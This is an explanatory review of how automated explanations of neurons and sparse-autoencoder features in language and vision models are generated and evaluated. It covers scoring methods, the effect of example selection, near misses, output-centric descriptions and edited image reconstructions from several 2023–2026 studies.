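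3. **Score.** Compare the predictions $s_i$ with the real activations $a_i$ by calculating their correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are no help. The scale doesn't matter, so if the activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 2 score 1.

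In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited the published data and put that number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons. OpenAI also found that human explanations were still better than GPT-4's, and that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

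The score came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random. Including top excerpts helps when a neuron is rarely active. If it is active in one excerpt in a thousand, ten random excerpts will contain an active one only about 1% of the time, and the rest of the time there is nothing to predict. But this mixture makes some bad explanations look perfect.

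### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

An explanation can cover texts that don't activate the unit, and it can miss texts that do. Precision measures the first error and recall the second:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching texts that activate the unit}}{\text{all matching texts}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching texts that activate the unit}}{\text{all texts that activate the unit}}$$

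Suppose an invented feature fires on 100 texts in a collection of 100,000. The explanation "legal contracts" matches 50 texts, and 45 of these activate the feature. Its precision is 45 / 50 = 90%, but its recall is only 45 / 100 = 45%. The other 55 active texts are wills, statutes and letters from insurers. They mostly activate the feature less strongly than the contracts do:

| Rank by activation | Contracts | Other texts |
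|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 0 |
| 21–40 | 16 | 4 |
| 41–60 | 6 | 14 |
| 61–80 | 2 | 18 |
| 81–100 | 1 | 19 |

Someone who reads the top 20 texts sees only contracts and has no reason to doubt the explanation. If they instead read four texts from each of the five bands, they see about nine contracts and eleven other texts, and look for a broader label.

The five contracts that leave the feature inactive don't appear in the table, and no sample of active texts can include them, however it is spread over the ranking. Finding them requires running contracts through the model without first selecting for activation.

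A much broader explanation, "formal documents", might match 400 texts, 95 of them active. We can compare the two explanations by treating each text as simply active or inactive, and correlating that with whether it matches:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation over all 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 90% | 45% | 0.64 |
| Formal documents | 24% | 95% | 0.47 |

Both explanations almost always get a perfect score on five top texts and five random ones. All five top texts are contracts, which are also formal documents, and the five random texts will probably be inactive and match neither explanation. Even for "formal documents", the chance that any of the five random texts reveals an error is under 2%.

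*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found the same weakness in real units. The study took the correct concept for a unit and either deleted half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as right ones, which makes it too broad. A usable measure should give the altered concept a lower score. Correlation over a uniform sample did so for more than 99% of units in both tests. With a mixture of top and random inputs, adding wrong labels lowered the score for only 60% of units. Asking whether a label fits the top inputs, as Bau and colleagues asked their raters, never lowered the score when wrong labels were added.

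The mixture was also worse than uniform sampling at picking the right explanation from a list of candidates, for units whose correct concept was known. It scored 0.66, against 0.88 for uniform sampling, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Only five of the study's 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Most failures involved rare concepts. Nearly every measure detected the extra labels when a concept occurred in more than a tenth of the inputs, but SAE features are usually far rarer than that.

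### Which examples the explainer sees

The choice of examples also affects the explanation itself. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of choosing them. They showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short excerpts that activated an SAE feature and asked for an explanation. The excerpts were either the strongest ones, a random sample of all those that activated the feature, or a fixed number from each level of activation. (Excerpts drawn at random from the whole collection would be useless for this purpose, since most features are active on less than 0.1% of it.)

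Paulo and colleagues scored the explanations with yes-or-no questions, which are several times cheaper than having a language model predict exact activations. In *detection*, a language model is given the explanation and predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Both scores used 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. A third score, *embedding*, measures whether a small text model rates active excerpts as more similar to the explanation than inactive ones. The table shows median scores for features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. A random explanation gets about 0.51 on all three scores.

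| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of active excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Sampling excerpts more widely improved fuzzing and detection scores only slightly, and explanations based on the strongest excerpts scored higher on embedding. Scores varied much more between features, with the middle half of the fuzzing scores for these explanations running from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing the explainer 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, so the number of examples mattered about as much as how they were chosen.

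Although the average difference is small, individual features show large differences in both directions. From the strongest excerpts for one feature, Llama generated the explanation that it responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A sample of the whole range also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and an explanation that included them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff", and the strongest excerpts happened to contain only one of the words with those letters.

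For another feature, the strongest excerpts gave the better explanation. They were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89 on detection. Llama's explanation from the wider sample vaguely described prepositions, articles and words for possession, and scored 0.54, barely better than chance. Weak activations may be noise or belong to a pattern the explainer can't find. Either way, they can obscure a pattern that is obvious in the strongest excerpts.

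Explanations based on the strongest excerpts were better at rejecting inactive texts, but they recognised fewer active ones, especially weakly active ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring on the strongest excerpts alone would have hidden this difference. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that SAE features, which are less polysemantic than neurons, can be better described by their strongest inputs alone. That may hold for many of them, but the buffer feature is an exception, and a researcher could not have discovered this from its strongest excerpts.

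Fuzzing and detection can give an explanation different scores, and the difference can show where the explanation falls short. One explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was specific enough to identify the right words with once they were marked, but almost every text contains such verbs, so it didn't help identify which texts activate the feature. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of the explanations, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection.

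### Near misses

The 100 inactive excerpts in these tests were random, which makes them too easy. EleutherAI, the research group behind the comparison, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but random inactive excerpts would almost never expose the error because they seldom contain the word. A near miss, such as a text about a bus stop, would expose it because it resembles the active examples but should leave the feature inactive. The dog on the beach in the invented photographs is also a near miss.

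Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose taking near misses from features whose SAE directions are similar to the direction of the feature under study, since similar features often respond to related texts. Earlier work they cite found that many explanations could not distinguish between such features.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also makes an explanation look more useful than it is when active texts are rare. Suppose a model using the explanation accepts 60% of active texts and 10% of inactive ones. In a test with 100 of each, it accepts 60 active and 10 inactive texts, a precision of 86%. If only one text in a thousand is active, it accepts about 166 inactive texts for every active one it accepts, and its precision drops to 0.6%. An explanation with 75% accuracy on the balanced test can therefore be nearly useless for finding the feature's texts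 in a large collection.

Huang and colleagues avoided random texts by building a separate test for each neuron. They picked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each neuron's explanation and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fitted the explanation.

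Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the words that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it did not fit the explanation. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday evening but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

These were supposed to be the best explanations in the collection, and Huang and colleagues show with an example how they could score so well. A neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The ten-excerpt score will reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of excerpts do, the chance is

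$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p,$$

or 0.5% when one excerpt in a thousand contains that year.

The audit is somewhat harsh on recall. OpenAI claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest responses, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some of the missing half must be weak responses that nobody had claimed to explain. The low threshold doesn't excuse the precision result, though, because a neuron for days of the week should respond at least slightly to "Thursday".

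Some errors arise because ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". One of them reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean toppings, Italian food in general, or both, so whether it is right depends on who reads it. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, have since designed one for describing features. Descriptions in this language were as accurate as ordinary sentences, but shorter and more consistent. Consistency matters because different models can describe the same feature differently. On the public site Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 labels a GPT-2 feature as phrases related to the name "Random", while GPT-4o mini restricts it to the word "random" and its variations in publishing or media.

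### Describing a feature by what it does

These explanations all describe the inputs that activate a unit. OpenAI noted that they leave out the effects of that activation. A neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its top examples would be full stops in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's answers in the way their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar swaps for verbs, places and other concepts. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did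 much better, so useful neurons existed but the explanations failed to identify them.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe features directly by their effect. Their simpler method uses the matrix $W_U$ with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token it could produce next. They apply this matrix to the feature's own direction $v_f$, after the model's usual rescaling:

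$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and a language model summarises these tokens in a description. Computing $w$ takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts, so the method is network-centric. The other method runs 32 short random texts through the model, sets the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores rise or fall most. It needs more computation, but it measures the feature's effect through all the later layers, which the multiplication skips.

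One feature was activated by texts about business and competition, but the tokens it promoted were about war. Together, the texts and tokens suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions using two tests, one for a feature's inputs and one for its outputs. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers forced the feature to a high value while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, with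 a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test than descriptions from the two output methods. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the top-example descriptions passed, compared with 71% for the matrix method and 74% for the forced-activation method. Top-example descriptions did worse on the output test. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, 49% of them passed, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output methods. Combining the two kinds of description usually worked best on both tests.

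Like AUC, the input test is lenient towards explanations that are too narrow. "Legal contracts" would pass it easily, because the model's five positive examples would all be contracts and the test would not reveal the wills and statutes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* identifies this as a general weakness of tests that use newly generated inputs.

Paulo and colleagues found features whose inputs are hard to describe but whose effects are simple. One made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. It responded to many kinds of text in which such a word was likely to come next, so it scored only 0.6 on detection. In the same layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. A poor score on input tests therefore doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. Features of an SAE with random weights can also have describable inputs, but they scored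 worse than trained features when tested on their effects.

### Practice in 2026

Some researchers still generate explanations from top examples alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers to recognise images unlike the classifiers' training data. For each SAE feature, they gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated it most and asked what visual pattern or theme they shared. When they compared new images with the labels of the features active on them, the labels fitted familiar kinds of image better than unfamiliar or corrupted ones.

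Karmacharya and colleagues take this to mean that unfamiliar images activate inappropriate concepts. That is plausible, but the labels may be partly responsible. If an unfamiliar image activates a feature only moderately, the feature's label comes from images that activate it much more strongly. At that level, the buffer feature looked like a concept rather than a string of letters. Relabelling the features with images from several levels of activation would help to separate the two explanations. The detection method doesn't use the labels, so they don't affect its accuracy.

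*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) returns to the idea of revising explanations after testing them. It describes a system in which an AI agent proposes several competing explanations for a feature, writes prompts to distinguish them, and revises the explanations based on the results. The resulting explanations were better than those written in a single attempt. For the "stop" feature, an agent could write one sentence about a bus stop and another with "won't stop", which would take a long time to find by random sampling. However, the agent can only test the alternatives it thinks of. If a feature responded to the letters "buff" and the agent tested it only on text about buffers, the incorrect explanation "buffers" would pass every test.

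Even a good explanation will predict badly if the feature itself is unreliable. Huang and colleagues (the 2026 rewording study, by a different Huang) gave their GPT-2 SAEs four times as many features and let more of them be active at once. Rare features then stayed active after 58.5% of rewordings, down from 65.0%, though the increase in the total number of features contributed little to this drop. Common features stayed active after 95.6%. An explanation based on meaning applies equally to a text and its rewording, so for a typical rare feature in the larger SAE, its precision on reworded texts could not be much above 59%. A training penalty that keeps a feature ranked above its competitors when the wording changes raised the share of rewordings after which rare features stayed active by 8.8 percentage points.

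Some gaps are more systematic. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for words that start with S that does not fire on "short". This happens because SAEs are pushed to use few features at a time. Representing "short" with separate features for the word and its first letter would take two active features. If the word's feature also includes the direction for the first letter, the SAE needs only that feature, and the general one does not fire. Jin and colleagues show that common training methods favour this arrangement. They add a penalty that discourages features with similar directions from sharing one concept, and report that it reduces such gaps without worsening the SAE's reconstructions.

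The examples that activate the S feature, whether strongly or weakly, would all be words that start with S. "Short" would not be among them, and nobody would notice its absence among so many other S words. To find the gap, one would have to run a dictionary's worth of S words through the model and list those that don't activate the feature.

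## Telling apart properties that occur together: a 2026 study of bird images

A bird with densely speckled feathers necessarily has speckles. If one SAE feature responds to the presence of speckles and another to their density, both will be active on nearly the same birds and in the same places. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show features of this kind, one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. Three invented photographs show why ranking doesn't separate them:

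| Breast feathers | "Presence" feature | "Density" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Densely speckled | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Sparsely speckled | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 |

The presence and density features have the same top and bottom photographs. Only the sparsely speckled bird distinguishes them, and a display of the strongest and weakest examples omits it. Gu and colleagues propose changing the feature inside the network and turning the result back into a picture. Weakening the presence feature should remove the speckles, while weakening the density feature should only thin them out.

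### Matched pairs of photographs

To test whether such pictures help, the researchers trained SAEs on two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using photographs from NABirds and CUB (both of birds), Cars, and ImageNet. Each encoder divides a photograph into 256 patches, and each SAE has 16,384 features with a value for every patch. For each combination of collection and encoder, they randomly chose 1,000 features from those that passed several filters, and found five pairs of held-out photographs for each feature. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of the feature and predicted which photograph in each pair activates it more, where guessing would be right half the time.

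The two photographs in a pair had to be more alike in the encoder's overall representation than 99% of random pairs. They also had to activate the feature very differently, with one activation above the feature's 85th percentile and the other at most 15% as strong.

Matching makes it harder for a wrong explanation to score well. Suppose a feature responds to white tails, but the explanation is "bird in flight" because tails are easier to see in flight. In randomly chosen pairs, perhaps 80% of the strong photographs and 20% of the weak ones show flying birds. A judge using the wrong explanation then picks the right photograph in 64% of pairs, picks the wrong one in 4%, and guesses in the other 32%, for an accuracy of 80%. If matching means that in 90% of pairs both birds are flying or neither is, accuracy drops to about 54%. The photographs in the earlier choice tests with people were not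 matched in this way.

But matching may also select the SAE's mistakes. Suppose a feature for white tails fails to fire on one white-tailed bird, as the feature for S words failed on "short". That bird would match well with a similar one that does activate the feature, and no correct explanation could predict which of the two activates it. The highest possible accuracy is therefore unknown, and probably below 100%.

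### What each kind of evidence adds

The judge saw one of five kinds of explanation. The text was a sentence that the same model had written from the top examples. The top examples came with a coloured overlay marking the active patches, and the bottom examples were photographs with the lowest activation. The edited reconstructions showed each top photograph redrawn with the feature weakened and strengthened. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for DINOv3:

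| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Bottom examples made the largest difference. Averaged over both encoders and all four collections, they added 5.0 points to top examples alone, and reconstructions then added another 1.0. Bottom examples come from the same ranking as the top ones, so they require no decoder or editing.

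They helped much less on ImageNet (about 2 points) than on birds and cars (4 to 7 points). Most photographs give an SAE feature the same value, zero. In a collection of birds, any of these photographs is a useful contrast because it shows another bird, but in ImageNet it may show something unrelated, such as a truck.

Adding reconstructions to top examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet with DINOv3 but raised it in the other seven combinations. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right photograph easier to identify. That could explain a small gain but not a loss. They also mention that their ImageNet SAEs are less well trained. But SigLIP 2's ImageNet SAE had even more features that almost never fire than DINOv3's, and reconstructions helped slightly there, so the cause of the loss remains unclear.

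Accuracy depends heavily on which features are sampled. In two smaller experiments, each with 200 NABirds features and DINOv3, top examples with overlays gave accuracies of 70.6% and 63.4%. Adding reconstructions had a steadier effect, raising accuracy by 1.5 and 2.0 points, close to the 1.9-point gain in the main experiment.

The gain from 73.0% to 74.8% on NABirds is harder to interpret. According to the published prompts, the judge received overlays with all three kinds of evidence, but the prompt for top and bottom examples doesn't mention any. If the overlays were missing in that case, their absence could account for part of the 1.8-point gain. Replacing overlays with outlines around the active patches lowered the judge's accuracy with top examples from 70.6% to 67.0%, so overlays do affect its performance.

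The judge may also have matched pictures by eye without identifying the property. To check for this, the researchers had the model turn each kind of evidence into one sentence and predict from the sentence alone. For 200 NABirds features, predictions from sentences based on top and bottom examples were 67.3% accurate, compared with 67.1% when reconstructions were added. With the pictures themselves, adding reconstructions had raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. Gu and colleagues argue that a short sentence can't hold all the information in the pictures. Alternatively, the reconstructions may have given the judge more to match without making the property clearer.

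The study is a preprint and used no human judges. Its result for bottom examples probably carries over to people, since they also benefited from weakly activating images in the earlier choice tests. Whether the reconstructions would help people is unknown.

### Choosing the contrasting photograph

Gu and colleagues matched the photographs in the test, but did not match the bottom examples in the explanation to the top ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* pairs each of a unit's top images with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. If the top images show cats in cartons, the contrasting images might show cats without cartons, which would suggest that the unit responds to the carton.

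The method then removes what each pair has in common. If $p$ is CLIP's representation of a top image and $n$ that of its partner, both scaled to length 1, it calculates

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot n)\,n.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ changes nothing, and setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the whole component that $p$ shares with $n$. The label is the word that best fits the combined result for all pairs. For one feature whose top images nearly all contained spiders, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while this method chose "spider web". Images generated from the new label activated the feature strongly.

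Subtraction can also lead to a wrong label. For an elephant feature, the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. The method subtracted what these animals share with elephants, including being an animal, and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "African elephant".

In a test on images of skin lesions, contrasting images changed one label from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs", again distinguishing presence from density. However, the method works only if a suitable contrasting image exists. To distinguish the two speckle features, the collection would need sparsely speckled birds as well as plain ones. Unlike a near miss for a text feature, which someone can simply write, a photograph of the right bird has to be found.

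The photographs that a brain cell responds to most weakly can show what suppresses it, as well as which properties they lack. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used computer models of 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to predict responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A language model described what drives and what suppresses each neuron, based on the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest, and an image generator made new pictures to match the descriptions. In V4, a middle stage of visual processing, pictures of the suppressing properties pushed 97.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. In V1, an earlier stage, the figure was 56%.

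These results are predictions of the computer models, not new recordings from monkeys. The approach also wouldn't transfer directly to SAE features. They are normally already at zero when the property is missing, so a bottom photograph can't show what would push the activation lower.

### Changing one feature and redrawing the photograph

Even a well-chosen partner differs from the top photograph in many ways. Gu and colleagues avoid this by editing the photograph's own representation:

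1. Run the photograph through the encoder, stop before the last layer, and calculate the SAE features of every patch.
2. Select the patches where the chosen feature is most active, enough to cover 80% of its total activation and at least four.
3. In these patches, multiply the feature's activation $z$ by a factor $\gamma$, where 0 removes the feature and 4 makes it four times as strong.
4. Add only the resulting change to the patch's original representation $h$. If $w$ is the feature's decoder direction, the new representation is

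$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w.$$

5. Run the patches through the last layer and let a decoder turn them into a picture.

Step 4 keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the edited representation. Suppose a patch has the representation (5, 3), which the SAE rebuilds imperfectly as (4.6, 3.3), and that $z = 2$ and $w = (0, 1)$. Doubling the feature and using the SAE's output would give (4.6, 5.3), which changes the first number even though the feature affects only the second. Adding only the difference, (0, 2), to the original representation gives (5, 5).

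These errors can be large. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's representations of small ImageNet pictures with three kinds of SAE reconstruction, and classification accuracy fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%. When they kept the original representation and added only the change from amplifying its active features, accuracy rose to 58.1%.

The edited pictures allow a controlled comparison, which a ranking of photographs cannot, because the bird, its pose and the background start out the same in every version. For one NABirds feature, the top and bottom examples suggested pale tail feathers, but they could also be explained by the tail's pose, its prominence, or the bird being in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail a brighter white, which favours colour over the other explanations.

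The picture shows the effect of the feature's decoder direction, while top examples depend on its encoder direction. The two can differ: the language-model feature responded to texts about business but promoted words about war. A bright white tail in the picture is therefore good evidence of what the feature contributes but weaker evidence of what activates it.

### What the decoder has to get right

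The decoder is part of a representation autoencoder. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this design, which leaves a trained encoder unchanged and trains a decoder to reconstruct photographs from its representations. *RAE-AR* (2026) describes a training score that penalises differences from the original photograph and rewards pictures that look real. The reward for realism could reintroduce the confound. If white tails usually occur with grey backs, a decoder given a whiter tail may also make the back grey.

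Edited representations also differ from those the decoder was trained on. RAEv2, the version that Gu and colleagues used, trains its decoders with random noise added to the representations (*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, 2026). This should help them tolerate small random shifts, but an SAE direction isn't random, and quadrupling a feature may not be a small shift. The study's decoders also read only the encoder's last layer. In the paper that introduced RAEv2, *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got much better reconstructions by adding up several layers. Fine details of plumage may therefore be missing from the pictures.

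Putting the edited picture back through the encoder shows directly whether the feature increased or decreased as intended. For patch features, Gu and colleagues found that it did so in only 64.4% of edits. They attribute the failures to limitations of current SAEs and decoders. Showing only the pictures that pass this check might make the explanations more useful.

They had more success with features of the class token, which summarises the whole image. The decoder can't read this token, so they edited the patches that influence it. They calculated how sensitive the class-token feature is to each patch feature, multiplied this by the patch feature's activation, and kept the patch features with the largest totals. Edits along the combined direction of these features moved the class-token feature as intended in 87.0% of cases.

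An alternative is to move the patches directly along the class-token feature's gradient. At one strength, this raised the feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after the picture was drawn and encoded again, the feature was 18.5 below its starting point. An edit of the same size that combined 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the network, and it was still 33.9 above its starting point after the same steps. A strong response inside the network therefore does not guarantee that the picture shows the property.

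### Active in one place, caused by another

The overlays and edits both assume that a feature is active where its property appears. In a vision transformer, every patch receives information from the others, so a feature can be active on a patch that doesn't show its property. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a "despair" feature of CLIP that was most active on a patch of floor. They traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand, and in layer 22 about 14% had such a mismatch. For a feature like the "despair" one, the overlay would highlight the floor and the edit would change the floor's patches, rather than the pills.

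In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a model that handles images and text a blank white image. They add a feature's direction to every patch, so they don't have to choose a location, and ask the model what it sees. For one feature, the model had described a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms when shown the photographs that activated the feature most strongly. It described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries when given the blank image with the feature's direction added.

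The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. Given top photographs with heatmaps, the model described an animal for 125 features that concerned the background. It never made this error with the blank image. Adding the feature's direction to the top photographs reduced the number of errors only to 116, but covering the inactive parts of the photographs, without changing the network, reduced it to 23. These errors are probably less common across all features, because the researchers chose the 300 for their large differences between methods.

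Descriptions based on the blank image alone were worse on most measures. When tested on pictures generated from the descriptions, they had an AUC of 0.68 for Gemma 3's vision encoder, compared with 0.79 for descriptions based on top photographs with heatmaps and 0.84 for descriptions based on both. As in the bird study, editing the feature was most useful when combined with real examples.

The bird study largely leaves out these background features. Gu and colleagues excluded any feature with more than 20% of its activation outside the main object, such as a bird or car. They also excluded features that are active on too many images and those for which they couldn't find five matching pairs. Their accuracies therefore apply to fairly rare features of foreground objects. Since top photographs are especially misleading for backgrounds, the benefit of editing could well be larger for the excluded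 features.
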